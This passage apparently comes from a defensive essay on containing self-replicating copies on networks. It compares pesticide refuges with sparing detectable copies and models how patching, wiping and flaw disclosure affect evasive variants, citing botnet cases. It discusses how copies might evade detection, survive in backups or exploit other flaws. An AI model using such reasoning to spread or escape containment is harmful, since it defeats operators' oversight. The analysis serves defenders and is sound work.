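Farming has a longer record of containment than medicine. Hansen and colleagues describe a widespread belief in agriculture that pesticides stay effective longer when farmers use them to contain pests rather than to eradicate them. One common method is to leave a *refuge*, an area without the pesticide where susceptible insects can survive.

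Refuges work partly through competition, but mainly through mating. A rare resistant insect will probably mate with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring inherit the resistance gene from only one parent. If the gene protects only insects that inherit it from both, the pesticide still kills these offspring, which slows the spread of resistance.

Software copies don't mate, so sparing detectable copies can't dilute evasiveness in this way. If copies share files, evasiveness may even spread, since detectable copies could take on an evasive copy's disguise.

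### Shutting copies out without finding them

Patching a security flaw or closing an open port doesn't select for evasion, because it shuts out evasive and detectable copies alike, including those that hide only when they notice a threat.

Patching can also replace the competition that containment is meant to provide. In the competition model, a patched machine slows a copy's spread as much as an occupied one. Patching 500,000 of the million machines would therefore slow evasive copies as much as leaving 500,000 detectable copies running, without the harm those copies might do.

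If defenders patched half the places, the evasive copies in the table would at first double only every 13 days and would level off at about 260,000. If defenders patched 80%, both variants would shrink, because new copies would no longer replace the 5% lost to turnover each day. Wherever patching is possible, it removes most of the reason to spare detectable copies.

Defenders should ideally patch each machine as they clean it. Otherwise takedown frees it for the next intruder, as happened when Aisuru's operators seized devices that had been part of Rapper Bot.

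Patching does select for variants that exploit other flaws. Suppose detectable copies are spreading through a mostly uninfected network, and defenders patch half of the machines. Copies that rely on the patched flaw then grow by about 6.6% a day, while a variant that can use a second flaw on every machine grows by 18% a day. If that variant started as one in a thousand copies, it would catch up in about 60 days. But it might be no better at hiding, so defenders could still find it, and they could also patch the second flaw.

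Publishing a flaw so that people can fix it may also teach attackers how to use it. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw that let Kimwolf reach devices inside home networks. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that this slowed Kimwolf's spread somewhat, but that several other botnets then copied the method and began competing for the same devices. Because the vulnerable devices were still there, the disclosure may have helped rival botnets as much as it helped Kimwolf's victims.

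Some machines will never receive a patch, because their makers have stopped supporting them or their owners don't know how to update them. Companies can also protect their own servers by regularly wiping them and reinstalling clean software, whether or not they suspect an infection. Wiping a quarter of the machines every day would remove copies faster than they could spread, even if they would otherwise double every three days. Regular wiping would select for copies that survive in backups or return quickly after a wipe.

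Less frequent wiping could still make the disadvantage of evasion more useful to defenders, because evasive copies decline faster on a crowded network when turnover is higher. This works only if the network stays full and the evasive and detectable variants lose copies equally often.
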